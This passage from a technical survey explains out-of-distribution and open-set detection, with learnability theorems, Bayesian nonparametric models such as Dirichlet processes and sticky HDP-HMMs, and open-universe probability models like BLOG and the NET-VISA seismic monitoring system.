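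On the CIFAR-10 test, replacing softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class raised Tent's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This supports the argument that forcing the probabilities to sum to one makes unknowns harder to detect.

### Do better classifiers reject unknowns better?

In 2022, Sagar Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. This made special open-set methods harder to judge, since a new method could appear to reject unknowns better only because its network was a better classifier. It also suggested that researchers could make progress simply by training ordinary classifiers more carefully.

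Later work gives the scoring method a larger role. According to van den Bergh and colleagues, a follow-up study by Wang and colleagues found that scores that account for feature length generally work best. Van den Bergh and colleagues' own experiments suggest that training and scoring contribute nearly independently when a network trains only on known classes. One scoring method, GHOST, added about 1.5 percentage points with each of two training methods. They conclude that training mainly determines how well a system labels known inputs, and scoring mainly determines how well it rejects unknown ones.

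Part of the correlation can also come from the measure used. Unlike AUROC, a score that counts known images only if they are labelled correctly goes up when accuracy improves, even if the system rejects exactly the same inputs as before.

The correlation also has exceptions. In the test with house numbers, SoTTA was the most accurate adaptation method, labelling 86.3% of known images correctly, but it had the lowest AUROC, at 0.68. High accuracy on known images is therefore a good sign, but it cannot replace a test on unknowns.

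### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring cannot fix the main problem with detectors based on features or logits, which is that they don't directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network's output clearly favors one known label. Li and colleagues therefore regard the whole approach as misspecified.

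The simplest demonstration uses a network trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of new images from these classes correctly. But when it was given images of dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

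To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate known from unknown images using the features that an ImageNet network computes for them. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it has no examples of the unknowns. They treat one minus the oracle's AUROC on new images as the *irreducible error* of any method that uses those features. This is an estimate and not a strict limit, because a classifier that isn't restricted to a flat boundary might separate the groups better.

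Most of the information a detector needs may be present in the features but hard to find. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated known from unknown images. But they needed the unknown images to choose those directions, and directions that helped with one set of unknowns made the detector worse on others.

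Logit-based detectors failed both when a network was unsure about a known object and when it was confident about an unknown one. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects from the network's list of labels, so the network is reasonably unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell these photographs from near unknowns, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of stripes, which are not on the list, as about known objects. Across 14 networks, logit-based detectors that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones on average.

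A similar pattern appeared in text. A language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither was tested on two other datasets. Its detectors accepted more than 90% of the examples in each. This evidence is weaker than it looks because one of the datasets, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so a user might well want the system to accept its examples.

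Detectors can be useful even if the argument is right, because an indirect measure can still be informative, as a thermometer is for infection. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. In an earlier paper, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) observe that detection works reasonably well in practice and ask which properties of real data might explain this. Gursoy and Mansard accept that any single signal is fragile, so they combine several. The combination helped against attacks that did not target the detector, but its average AUROC on the held-out classes was 0.835, slightly below that of nearest neighbours alone.

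The disagreement is mostly about how far good results on one set of unknowns carry over to another. The experiment with dogs shows that a detector can fail completely on a class that closely resembles a known one, but many other unknowns in the benchmarks are easier to detect.

### Outliers, extra classes, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues also tested the most common ways of improving detectors. In their CIFAR-10 tests, outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on known classes that had changed in appearance by more than 10 percentage points. A network trained to have low confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar images can also have low confidence on a blurred photograph of a known object.

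They then trained the network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "unseen" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Van den Bergh and colleagues got better results with far more varied outliers, so the two findings are compatible. But a designer often cannot tell in advance whether the outliers cover the kinds of unknown that will later appear.

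Another approach uses *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which model is right. It can be estimated by training several networks, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree, in the hope that they will agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, there would be almost no doubt about the best cat-dog classifier, but it could still be shown an airplane. They illustrated this with a Bayesian approximation, which represents uncertainty about the weights of a network's last layer as a probability distribution. As they added more images of known classes, detection of unknowns got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

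The objection is strongest for models that settle on one answer. Separately trained networks might continue to disagree about airplanes even with a very large training set, because the training data doesn't determine how they should respond to them. But they aren't guaranteed to disagree, since they may all have learned to treat pointed shapes as ears.

Larger models trained on more data learn more varied features, and Li and colleagues agree that this generally helps. But progress on near unknowns was slow. The largest of 12 models, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, still had an irreducible error of more than 5%, and the best practical detector performed well below the oracle.

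### Why a good density model can be a poor detector

A generative model can estimate the density of the known data, p(x), without class labels, but it can still give unknown images a higher likelihood than known ones, as in the example of CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Li and colleagues argue that estimating p(x) is also a different task from deciding whether x is unknown, which requires comparing p(x) with the density of x among unknowns.

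They illustrate this with numbers on a line. Known values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unknown values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the known curve exactly gives lower density to values farther from 0, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose curve is centred far to the left, gives lower density to values farther to the right. Its AUROC is 0.92, because the unknowns tend to be on the right. If the unknowns were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, and the correct model's would still be 0.86. So the best detector depends on where the unknowns are, but the accurate model is a safer choice when nobody knows that in advance.

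Probability density also depends on how a quantity is measured. Suppose the side of a cube is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 3 cm. All cubes then have the same density when measured by length, but the largest have a ninth of the density of the smallest when measured by volume, because the same small range of lengths covers a wider range of volumes for larger cubes. A threshold on density could therefore accept or reject the same large cube depending on whether it is measured by length or volume.

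The image to which a model assigns the highest density may be very unusual. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model draws each number independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. A completely mid-grey image then has the highest density, but the model would almost never generate one, because some of the numbers nearly always differ from the average. Some researchers therefore measure whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. Li and colleagues warn that "typical" has several definitions and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

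*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a rival explanation by Zhang and colleagues, who consider it implausible that the unknowns of interest lie where the true density of known data is high. They instead blame small errors in the estimated density. If they are right, better density models should eventually help, but the experiments by Li and colleagues are not encouraging. When they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features fit the known data less well, it became better at detecting unknowns. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, also failed badly as a detector when they used its training loss as the score.

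### What it would mean to guarantee detection

A guarantee has to cover unknowns that nobody has seen. Fang and colleagues define this precisely. A *domain* consists of a distribution of known data and a distribution of unknown data. The learner receives n labelled examples S from the known distribution and chooses a rule A(S), which labels each input as one of the known classes or as unknown. Its risk R is its average loss on a mixture of known and unknown inputs. Detection is *learnable* for a set of domains if there is a learning method A such that, for every domain in the set,

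average of [R(A(S)) − lowest risk of any available rule] ≤ ε(n)

where the average is over possible training sets and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, with enough known data the method should do nearly as well as the best available rule, whatever the unknowns in that set turn out to be.

If the set contains every possible domain, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where the available rules never differ about what to reject. The proof depends on the fact that the training data contain no information about how common unknowns will be. If α is the share of unknowns, the same rule therefore has to be nearly optimal for every value of α. It must be nearly as good as possible on known inputs alone and also on unknown inputs alone. This leads to a requirement that they call the linear condition:

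lowest total risk = (1 − α) × lowest risk on known inputs + α × lowest risk on unknown inputs

The condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose fish of a known species are equally likely to have any length from 10 to 30 cm, and those of an unknown species any length from 20 to 40 cm. The detector measures only length. Accepting every fish gives no errors on the known species, and rejecting every fish gives none on the unknown species, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half of the fish are unknown, a fish between 20 and 30 cm is equally likely to be either species, so any rule is wrong for half of the fish in that range. Half of all fish are in that range, so the total risk is at least 25%.

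The best decision for the overlapping lengths depends on α. The detector should accept fish of these lengths if unknown fish are rare and reject them if unknown fish are common. The training data are identical in both cases, so more specimens of the known species would not help.

Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem for domains in which known and unknown inputs never overlap. It applies when the available rules have a finite *VC dimension*, as most neural networks do. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally ensures that a classifier can be learned, but it does not ensure that one can learn to recognize unknowns. They proved similar results for AUROC.

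### Conditions that make a guarantee possible

Fang and colleagues also identified cases in which detection is learnable. When known and unknown inputs never overlap, a sufficiently large standard network can learn to separate them if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels for each colour value, so the theorem does not imply that any realistic number of examples would be enough.

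Another result is that, for a set of domains with a finite number of known distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each known distribution, a single rule is nearly optimal on the known data and on every set of unknowns that might accompany it. Far unknowns can meet such conditions. If known and unknown inputs are at least a minimum distance apart and the range of inputs is limited, the nearest-neighbour method is guaranteed to work with enough data. Near unknowns may overlap with known inputs, and Fang and colleagues did not determine when detecting them is feasible.

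Garov and Chaudhuri ask whether the definition is too strict. It requires *uniform* learnability, meaning that one sample size must be enough for every domain in the set. They also consider *non-uniform* learnability, where the method must eventually stop and produce a good detector, but nobody has to state in advance how many examples it will need. That number might be much larger if, for example, the known species has a rare variety.

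Under this weaker definition, a minimum distance between known and unknown inputs is enough. Suppose any unknown fish differs in length from every possible known fish by more than 2 cm. The detector can then accept any fish within 2 cm of a known specimen. With specimens of 20, 21, 22 and 30 cm, it accepts lengths from 18 to 24 cm and from 28 to 32 cm. It never accepts an unknown fish, but it may reject a known one of 26 cm until a specimen of similar length arrives.

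If the known fish all lie within a 20 cm range, ten intervals of 2 cm cover it, so a sample size can be fixed in advance. The detector works well once every interval that contains a meaningful share of the fish has a specimen. But the number of such regions grows quickly with the number of measurements, reaching at least 10²⁰ with 20 measurements.

The table summarises the results of Garov and Chaudhuri for inputs described by two or more numbers. In every row, known and unknown inputs do not overlap.

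| Additional assumption | Learnable eventually? | Sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Minimum distance between known and unknown | Yes | Only if the known data have a limited range |
| Known or unknown density changes smoothly | Yes | Only if the known data have a limited range |
| Known region is convex | No | No |
| Known region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

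The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a more limited set of rules would make detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every domain in which known and unknown inputs don't overlap. If 10% of inputs are unknown, this limit is 9%, while a system that accepts everything has an error of 10%. The limit exists because a finite sample leaves gaps that might contain known inputs in one domain and unknown inputs in another.

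The smoothness result is the most relevant to near unknowns, because it doesn't require a gap between known and unknown data. If the density of known data falls gradually to zero at its edge, few known inputs lie near that edge, so a detector can reject everything there while wrongly rejecting few known inputs.

If the region of known inputs is convex, every point between two known inputs is also known, so a detector can accept everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains its training examples. This fails if nearly all the known data lie exactly on a circle. The shape is then a polygon that touches the circle only at the training examples, so the detector rejects almost every new example of the known data. Requiring the known distribution to have a density rules out this case.

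Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. That is plausible, but the properties partly concern the unknowns, so we cannot confirm them from known data alone. For example, the rule for fish is safe only if the 2 cm gap exists.

### When the known classes change too

Most guarantees assume that the known classes stay as they were in training. But a hospital might receive tissue samples from a new region, where familiar tumours occur in different proportions and a new type appears. A detector could then flag familiar tumours merely because they were rarer in training. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) introduces CoLOR, a method for this situation.

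CoLOR needs labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one, which must already include the unknown class. It also requires that some available rule perfectly separate the unknown class from the known ones, and that every known input that can occur in the new setting was also possible in the old one. Chaudhari and colleagues proved that some assumption of this kind is necessary. A weaker condition is enough when only the proportions of the known classes change, but it no longer guarantees results better than chance when the known classes can change in other ways.

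A common alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish old data from new and treat whatever looks new as unknown. Suppose a traffic camera's old data consist of 900 daytime and 100 night-time images. The new data contain 200 daytime images, 700 night-time images and 100 images of an unfamiliar vehicle. Night-time images are seven times as common in the new data, so the classifier is likely to flag them as unknown, even though the old data also include such images. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would rank the vehicle higher still, because the vehicle never appears in the old data, but it may not do so with limited data.

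For each of several shares of the new data, CoLOR looks for a rule that flags that share while flagging as little of the old data as possible. It then keeps the rule that flags the most new data without flagging more than about 1% of the old data. In the example, a rule that flags 80% of the new data would include the night-time images and so also flag 10% of the old data. A rule that flags 10% of the new data can select the unfamiliar vehicle and nothing from the old data, so CoLOR would keep it.

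Chaudhari and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a simplified version has an AUROC above 0.9 with high probability, while that of the common alternative, the old-versus-new classifier, is below 0.5. But the theorem covers linear models with one known class and bell-shaped data. It also requires the new class to be rare. If the old and new datasets are the same size, the new class can make up at most about 0.2% of the new data.

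CoLOR also outperformed existing methods in experiments with neural networks on photographs and product reviews, where the new class averaged between 7% and 16% of the new data. The theorem does not cover these experiments, but they are evidence that the method works more widely.

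## Can a probability model make room for states and objects nobody listed?

A detector can reject an unknown input, but doing so does not add a category for it. Some probability models do not fix the number of categories in advance. When an observation fits none of the existing categories well, such a model can create another, using the ordinary rules of probability to determine when. Other models do the same for individual objects, such as aircraft or earthquakes. All of these models need an estimate of how likely something new is.

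### The chance that the next observation is new

Suppose a biologist's light trap has caught 100 moths, and 12 species appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is 12%, the number of species seen once divided by the number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

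The estimate works because any of the 100 moths was equally likely to arrive last. Twelve of them belong to species that do not occur among the other 99 moths, so the last arrival had a 12 in 100 chance of being a new species. The next moth should have nearly the same chance. The estimate is rough for small samples, since another night's catch might easily have had 9 or 15 species caught only once.

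A hospital could use the same calculation to check a list of diagnoses. If doctors record the final diagnosis of 1,000 patients with rashes, and 30 diagnoses occur only once, about 3% of future patients should have a diagnosis that is not yet in the records.

Good–Turing assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so a "new" species is one that was there all along but had not yet been trapped. If a storm blows in moths from another country, the 12% no longer applies. Good–Turing therefore doesn't contradict the proof by Fang and colleagues, which relies on training data containing no information about how common unknowns will be. The estimate also doesn't show what the new species look like.

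### Dirichlet processes

A *Dirichlet process* builds the chance of something new into a probability model. If n observations have arrived so far, and nₖ of them belong to category k, the next observation has these probabilities:

P(existing category k) = nₖ / (n + α)

P(new category) = α / (n + α)

The designer chooses α or estimates it from data. If α is 1, the chance of a new category after 99 observations is 1%, and a category with 60 of the 99 members has a 60% chance of gaining the next one. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after an imaginary restaurant with infinitely many tables, where each customer is more likely to join a table with more people.

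A second description of the process shows how infinitely many categories can have probabilities that sum to one. The first category gets a random share of a stick of length 1, the second gets a random share of what remains, and so on. The length of each piece is its category's probability. If α is 1, each break removes half of the remaining stick on average, so the average lengths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Some of the stick always remains for categories that have not yet appeared.

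The number of categories grows slowly. With α at 1, the expected number is about 5 after 100 observations, 7 or 8 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000.

Unlike Good–Turing, the rule does not use the number of categories that have appeared only once. An α of 1 gives the biologist's next moth a 1% chance of being a new species. Raising α to 13.6 gives the right 12%, but after 10,000 moths the chance falls to 0.14%, even if the trap is still catching many species for the first time. A generalisation called the *Pitman–Yor process* adds a number d between 0 and 1 and changes the chance of a new category to (α + dK)/(n + α), where K is the number of categories so far. With α = 1 and d = 0.5, the chance of a new category after 99 observations in 20 categories is 11%. The process suits data with many rare kinds, such as words or surnames.

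A *Dirichlet process mixture* combines the rule with measurements. Suppose a machine has produced 60 sensor readings around 20 and 39 around 35, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, and the next reading is 28. The model also needs a distribution for the average reading of a new category. Here, that average is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, which gives a new category a density of about 0.01 at any reading in that range.

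| Category | Prior | Density at 28 | Prior × density | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 20 | 60% | 0.00007 | 0.00004 | 13% |
| Around 35 | 39% | 0.00044 | 0.00017 | 55% |
| New | 1% | 0.01 | 0.00010 | 32% |

A reading of 50 would almost certainly belong to a new category. But the result at 28 depends on the range chosen for new averages. If that range were 0 to 1,000, the density would be a tenth as high and the chance of a new category would drop from 32% to about 5%. Smyth faced the same choice when setting the limits of the "unknown" state for NASA's antenna.

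The Dirichlet process mixture improves on a single "unknown" state because it learns from the readings it puts in a new category. Once a category contains the reading of 28, a second reading near 28 fits it about fourteen times as well as it fits another new category. Two different unlisted faults can also get separate categories, whereas Smyth's model would put both in the same state.

However, the process cannot retire a category. It ignores the order of the observations, so a category with 60 of the first 99 readings keeps its 60% probability even if the fault that caused them was repaired fifty readings ago.

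### Hidden Markov models with unlimited states

An *infinite hidden Markov model* applies these rules to a system that moves between hidden states, such as the cutting tool that is either sharp or worn. Each state needs its own row of transition probabilities, but giving each row a separate Dirichlet process would prevent the rows from sharing new states. If the tool can chip whether it is sharp or worn, each of the two rows would create its own new state, and the model could not represent both as the same condition.

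The *hierarchical* version solves this with one shared list of states. State k has an overall weight βₖ on this list, and the remaining weight is reserved for states that have not appeared. Given these weights, the chance of moving from state j to state k is

(nⱼₖ + αβₖ) / (nⱼ + α)

where nⱼₖ is the number of past moves from j to k and nⱼ is the number of all past moves from j, including those where the system stayed in j. If α is 4, the reserved weight is 0.05 and a state has 10 recorded moves, the chance of moving to an entirely new state is 0.2/14, or 1.4%.

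The formula also gives every transition between known states a probability above zero. In the simulated machine described earlier, an ordinary hidden Markov model could never learn that state 4 had begun to lead to state 3. With this formula, if state 3 has a weight of 0.25 and state 4 has 100 recorded moves, none of them to state 3, that transition still has a probability of about 1%.

A weakness of the hierarchical model is that it has no built-in tendency to stay in the same state. A state with a weight of 0.15 and no recorded moves has only a 15% chance of continuing to the next step. The model therefore tends to switch rapidly among several nearly identical states when fitted to a noisy stretch of data. *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2009) gives a simulated example in which this switching persisted after 30,000 rounds of fitting.

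Their "sticky" version adds a number κ to the count of times each state has followed itself, and learns κ from the data. If κ is 16, the new state's chance of continuing rises from 15% to (0.6 + 16)/(4 + 16), or 83%. Its average stay rises from 1.2 steps to 5.9.

### Counting the speakers in a meeting

Fox and colleagues tested the sticky model on *speaker diarization*, the task of working out who spoke when in a recording. The program is not given a list of the speakers or told how many there are. Older methods usually cut the recording into segments and merged similar ones until the remaining segments differed by more than a threshold. Results depended heavily on that threshold, and a poor choice could split one speaker into two or merge different speakers.

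The test used 21 recorded meetings from evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A program removed the silences and described each quarter-second of sound with 19 numbers. In the example above, a new speaker would talk for 0.3 seconds on average under the basic model and 1.5 seconds under the sticky one. Real speakers rarely talked for less than half a second at a time, and a model with an average turn of 2.5 seconds fitted the data reasonably well. Unlike the basic hierarchical model, the sticky model performed as well as the best systems of the time.

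To achieve this, the team also had to let each speaker produce many kinds of sound, because one bell curve per speaker fitted the data poorly. They gave each speaker a separate Dirichlet process mixture. This created an ambiguity, because a hiss followed by a vowel could be one person making two sounds or two people making one each. Stickiness largely resolves it by making it more probable that sounds alternating within a fraction of a second come from the same person.

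The fitting method repeatedly revises its estimates for the whole recording, so it is better suited to labelling a finished recording than to detecting a new speaker as soon as they start to speak.

### Do these models find too many categories?

Researchers often use Dirichlet process mixtures to estimate how many categories the data contain. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, showed that this estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. In their example, the data come from a single bell curve, and the model is a mixture of bell curves of the same width. As the number of observations grows, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, one cluster, falls to zero.

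This happens because there are so many ways to split off a stray observation. With 100 observations and α at 1, the prior probability that all belong to one cluster is 1%. The prior probability that one particular observation is alone and the other 99 are together is only 1 in 9,900. But any of the 100 observations could be the one alone, so these splits have a total prior probability of about 1%, the same as for one cluster.

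More data cannot rule out the wrong explanation here, as it normally would, because two clusters fit the data almost as well as one when the second has a single member and nearly the same average as the first. Miller and Harrison proved that splits that put a single observation in the second cluster are enough to keep the probability of one cluster from settling above 74%. When splits that put two, three or more observations there are also counted, the probability goes to zero.

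Miller and Harrison extended the basic result to Pitman–Yor mixtures and many other kinds of data in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013). A later paper, *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), proved it for an even wider family of mixture models. A Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves can still estimate the overall distribution of the data correctly in the long run, because extra clusters barely affect the estimate if their weights are tiny.

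It is less clear how much the problem matters with ordinary amounts of data. The sum that drives the probability to zero in the proof grows only logarithmically. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that nobody knows how quickly the error develops in general, and that the choice of α may matter more in a finite sample.

One common remedy is to ignore very small clusters. Miller and Harrison object that this abandons the original model, and that it is unclear which model would justify the new procedure. A more practical objection is that a new fault or disease starts as a cluster with one member, so anyone looking for new categories this way would discard it just when early warning is most useful.

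Miller and Harrison prefer to put a prior directly on the number of categories. The model first draws a finite number, such as 3 or 12, and then draws the categories. With enough data, this *mixture of finite mixtures* converges to the true number under broad conditions. Researchers disagree about how difficult the computation is. Miller and Harrison found it nearly identical to that for a Dirichlet process mixture, while *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* describes it as notoriously harder, for example when there are many categories. The same paper reports another solution, which is to keep the Dirichlet process and learn α from the data under a suitable prior.

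The finite model's guarantee requires the true number of categories to be finite and their shapes to match the model's assumptions. Real data often break the second condition. Pohle and colleagues found that extra states absorb outliers and daily patterns in animal movements. A prior on the number of states would not prevent this. When either kind of model adds a category, it is therefore better to examine the data before treating the category as a discovery.

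### Models whose worlds contain different objects

The models above leave the number of categories open. In an *open-universe probability model*, the possible worlds differ in which objects exist. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced BLOG (short for "Bayesian logic"), a formal language for writing such models.

*Unifying Logic and Probability* extends the burglar alarm example to an unknown number of houses in an unknown number of geological fault regions. BLOG describes how many objects there are with *number statements*:

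#Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3)

#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4)

The first statement makes one, two or three regions equally likely. The second gives each region r between zero and four houses, with each number equally likely. FaultRegion is an *origin function*, which links each house to the region that produced it. Other statements give each region an earthquake with probability 0.002 and each house a burglary with probability 0.003. The chance that a house's alarm sounds depends on whether the house has been burgled and whether its region has had an earthquake.

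A program generates a possible world by drawing the number of regions, then the number of houses in each, and then the earthquakes, burglaries and alarms. The probability of the world is the product of the probabilities of these draws. For example, a world with one region, one house, no earthquake, no burglary and no alarm has probability 1/3 × 1/5 × 0.998 × 0.997 × 0.99, or about 0.066.

The model has 317,680,374 worlds with a probability above zero. Each house can be in four conditions, since it may or may not have a burglary and may or may not have an alarm. A region with zero to four houses can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 conditions. This doubles to 682 because each region may or may not have an earthquake. One, two or three regions give 682 + 682² + 682³ worlds. If the number of regions followed a Poisson distribution instead of being limited to three, it would have no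 upper limit, and there would be infinitely many worlds.

Every object in BLOG also carries a record of its origin, such as "third house in the second region", so only one sequence of draws can produce a given world. Without these records, a program would have to find every sequence that led to the same world and add up their probabilities.

*Markov logic*, an earlier approach, attaches weights to logical statements instead of describing how objects arise. It works poorly when the number of objects changes. Weights learned from a town with ten houses may be wrong for a town with fifty, and adding irrelevant objects can change the answer to a question by any amount. BLOG avoids this by modelling the existence of objects separately from their properties.

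### Inferring an aircraft that nobody saw

Suppose the number of aircraft near an airport has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. A radar detects each aircraft with probability 0.9 and never gives a false alarm. It shows one blip. The model can calculate the chance that another aircraft is present by comparing the worlds that could have produced this picture:

| Aircraft | Prior | Chance of exactly one blip | Prior × chance | Posterior |
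|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.9 | 0.331 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 0.184 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.033 | 9.0% |
| 3 or more | 0.080 | varies | 0.002 | 0.5% |

If each aircraft has a 10% chance of escaping detection, the number of undetected aircraft has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.1. The chance of at least one undetected aircraft is therefore 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%.

With a Poisson prior, the answer would be the same whether the radar showed five blips or none, because the numbers of detected and undetected aircraft are independent. With other priors, the number of blips matters. If there were either one aircraft or two, with equal probability, a single blip would give a 17% chance of a second aircraft. If aircraft always flew in pairs, a single blip would make a second aircraft certain. The accuracy of the calculation therefore depends on the assumptions about how many objects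 there are and how often the sensor misses them.

The hidden aircraft in this example leaves no trace, but if objects affect one another, the visible ones can provide evidence about the hidden ones. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence this way, from irregularities in the motion of Uranus.

### Matching citations

An early application dealt with the misspelled citations that made CiteSeer count the same book many times. In the model, an unknown number of researchers have names and write papers with titles. Other people cite the papers and sometimes make mistakes in the names or titles. From the citation text alone, the program infers which papers exist and which citations refer to each one. The designer needs only a rough idea of the number of researchers, because the prior on that number spans several orders of magnitude.

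On four standard test sets, a version of this model made a half to a third as many errors as CiteSeer. It learned without labeled examples of matching citations. It can also use clearer citations of a paper to interpret an unclear one, for example to work out where the authors' names end and the title begins.

### Detecting earthquakes and nuclear tests

The largest practical test of an open-universe model is NET-VISA, a program for monitoring compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors that record vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air. On any day, an unknown number of earthquakes and explosions occur, and each may trigger detections at many stations. About 90% of the detections are false alarms caused by local noise and other disturbances.

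NET-VISA models how many events occur, where and when they happen, and how strong they are. It also estimates the chance that each station detects each type of wave from an event, given the event's size, depth and distance. A station's failure to detect an event therefore counts as evidence against it. If a supposed earthquake had an 80% chance of registering at each of five stations, and none of them recorded it, the missed detections alone multiply its probability by 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003.

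NET-VISA searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reports that the existing automatic bulletin missed 27.4% of the 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, or about 7,500, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%, or about 3,000. Comparisons with denser regional networks also showed that NET-VISA found up to 50% more real events than the CTBTO's expert analysts listed in their final bulletins.

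NET-VISA uses past earthquakes to estimate where new events are likely, which raised the concern that it might overlook explosions in places without earthquakes. To prevent this, the model also allows for explosions anywhere on Earth. The North Korean nuclear test of February 2013 received a total score of 821.5, after a deduction of only 12.7 for its unusual location. NET-VISA's estimate of its position was 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance. The same deduction would matter more for a much smaller explosion detected by only a few stations.

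Analysts at the CTBTO have used NET-VISA since January 2018 to find events that the older software missed. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic bulletin contained 86% of the events in the analysts' reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for the older software. The reviewed bulletin did not include 53% of the events in NET-VISA's bulletin and 56% of those in the older software's. Some of these were real events that too few stations had recorded to qualify for the reviewed bulletin.

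These figures probably understate NET-VISA's advantage, because the analysts started from the older software's bulletin and were more likely to confirm events it contained. In a later comparison of two 1,200-day periods, the analysts' fullest bulletin listed 4.6% more events after NET-VISA's introduction, or about seven more a day. NET-VISA did slightly worse on events more than 300 km deep, though there were few of these.

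At first, the program updated most of its seismic estimates every week from the previous 60 days of analysts' results. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes estimates based on five to ten years of data, which would stay in use for a year or longer. These should make the bulletins more consistent, although averages over many years respond more slowly when a station's behaviour changes. In 2025, a technical working group of the treaty's member states approved this version as the new starting point for the analysts' work (CTBTO, 2026), 16 years after researchers first presented the idea.

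### Searching through possible worlds

The aircraft table listed every possible world, but a realistic open-universe model has far too many for a program to list. The usual alternative is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which takes a random walk among possible worlds and visits the more probable ones more often. For example, the share of time it spends in worlds with a hidden aircraft estimates the probability that there is one.

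In the aircraft example, the walk can start in the world with one visible aircraft and no hidden ones. At each step, the program tosses a coin to decide whether to propose adding a hidden aircraft or removing one. It always accepts a move to a more probable world, and accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new world's probability divided by the current world's. A world with one hidden aircraft is a tenth as probable as a world with none, so the program accepts the first addition one time in ten. It accepts a second one time in twenty. It always accepts a removal if there is a hidden aircraft to remove. Over a long walk, it spends 9.5% of its steps in worlds with at least one hidden aircraft.

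The method can also handle models with infinitely many objects, because it needs to represent only the parts of a world that affect the evidence or the question. Milch proved that BLOG's general-purpose version converges to the right answer for any properly constructed model, under standard technical conditions, but the proof gives no practical limit on how long this takes.

The walk can be slow partly because random proposals rarely fit the evidence. If a program adds an earthquake at a random place and time during one day, the chance that it lands within 100 km and 10 seconds of a particular real earthquake is about 1 in 70 million. NET-VISA instead starts from a detection, works out where an event could have occurred to produce it, and adds a candidate there. It then tries small changes in the candidate's position, time, depth and size. It also reassigns detections between events and removes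 candidates that explain too little.

A second reason is that the walk can get stuck. Suppose it has wrongly merged two papers, each cited ten times, into one. Separating them would give a much more probable world, but a program that moves one citation at a time must first create a new paper for a single citation. If that step makes the world a thousand times less probable, the program will reject it 999 times out of 1,000. Moving all ten citations together would solve the problem, but somebody has to write a procedure that proposes such moves.

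In 2015, *Unifying Logic and Probability* described general-purpose inference for BLOG and similar languages as too slow for most real applications. Programs that generated code for a particular model had made BLOG more than 100 times faster, but most applications still needed specially designed proposals. Slow inference does not fully explain why NET-VISA took so long to be fully adopted, because that period also included years of testing and an extension to sound waves in air and water.

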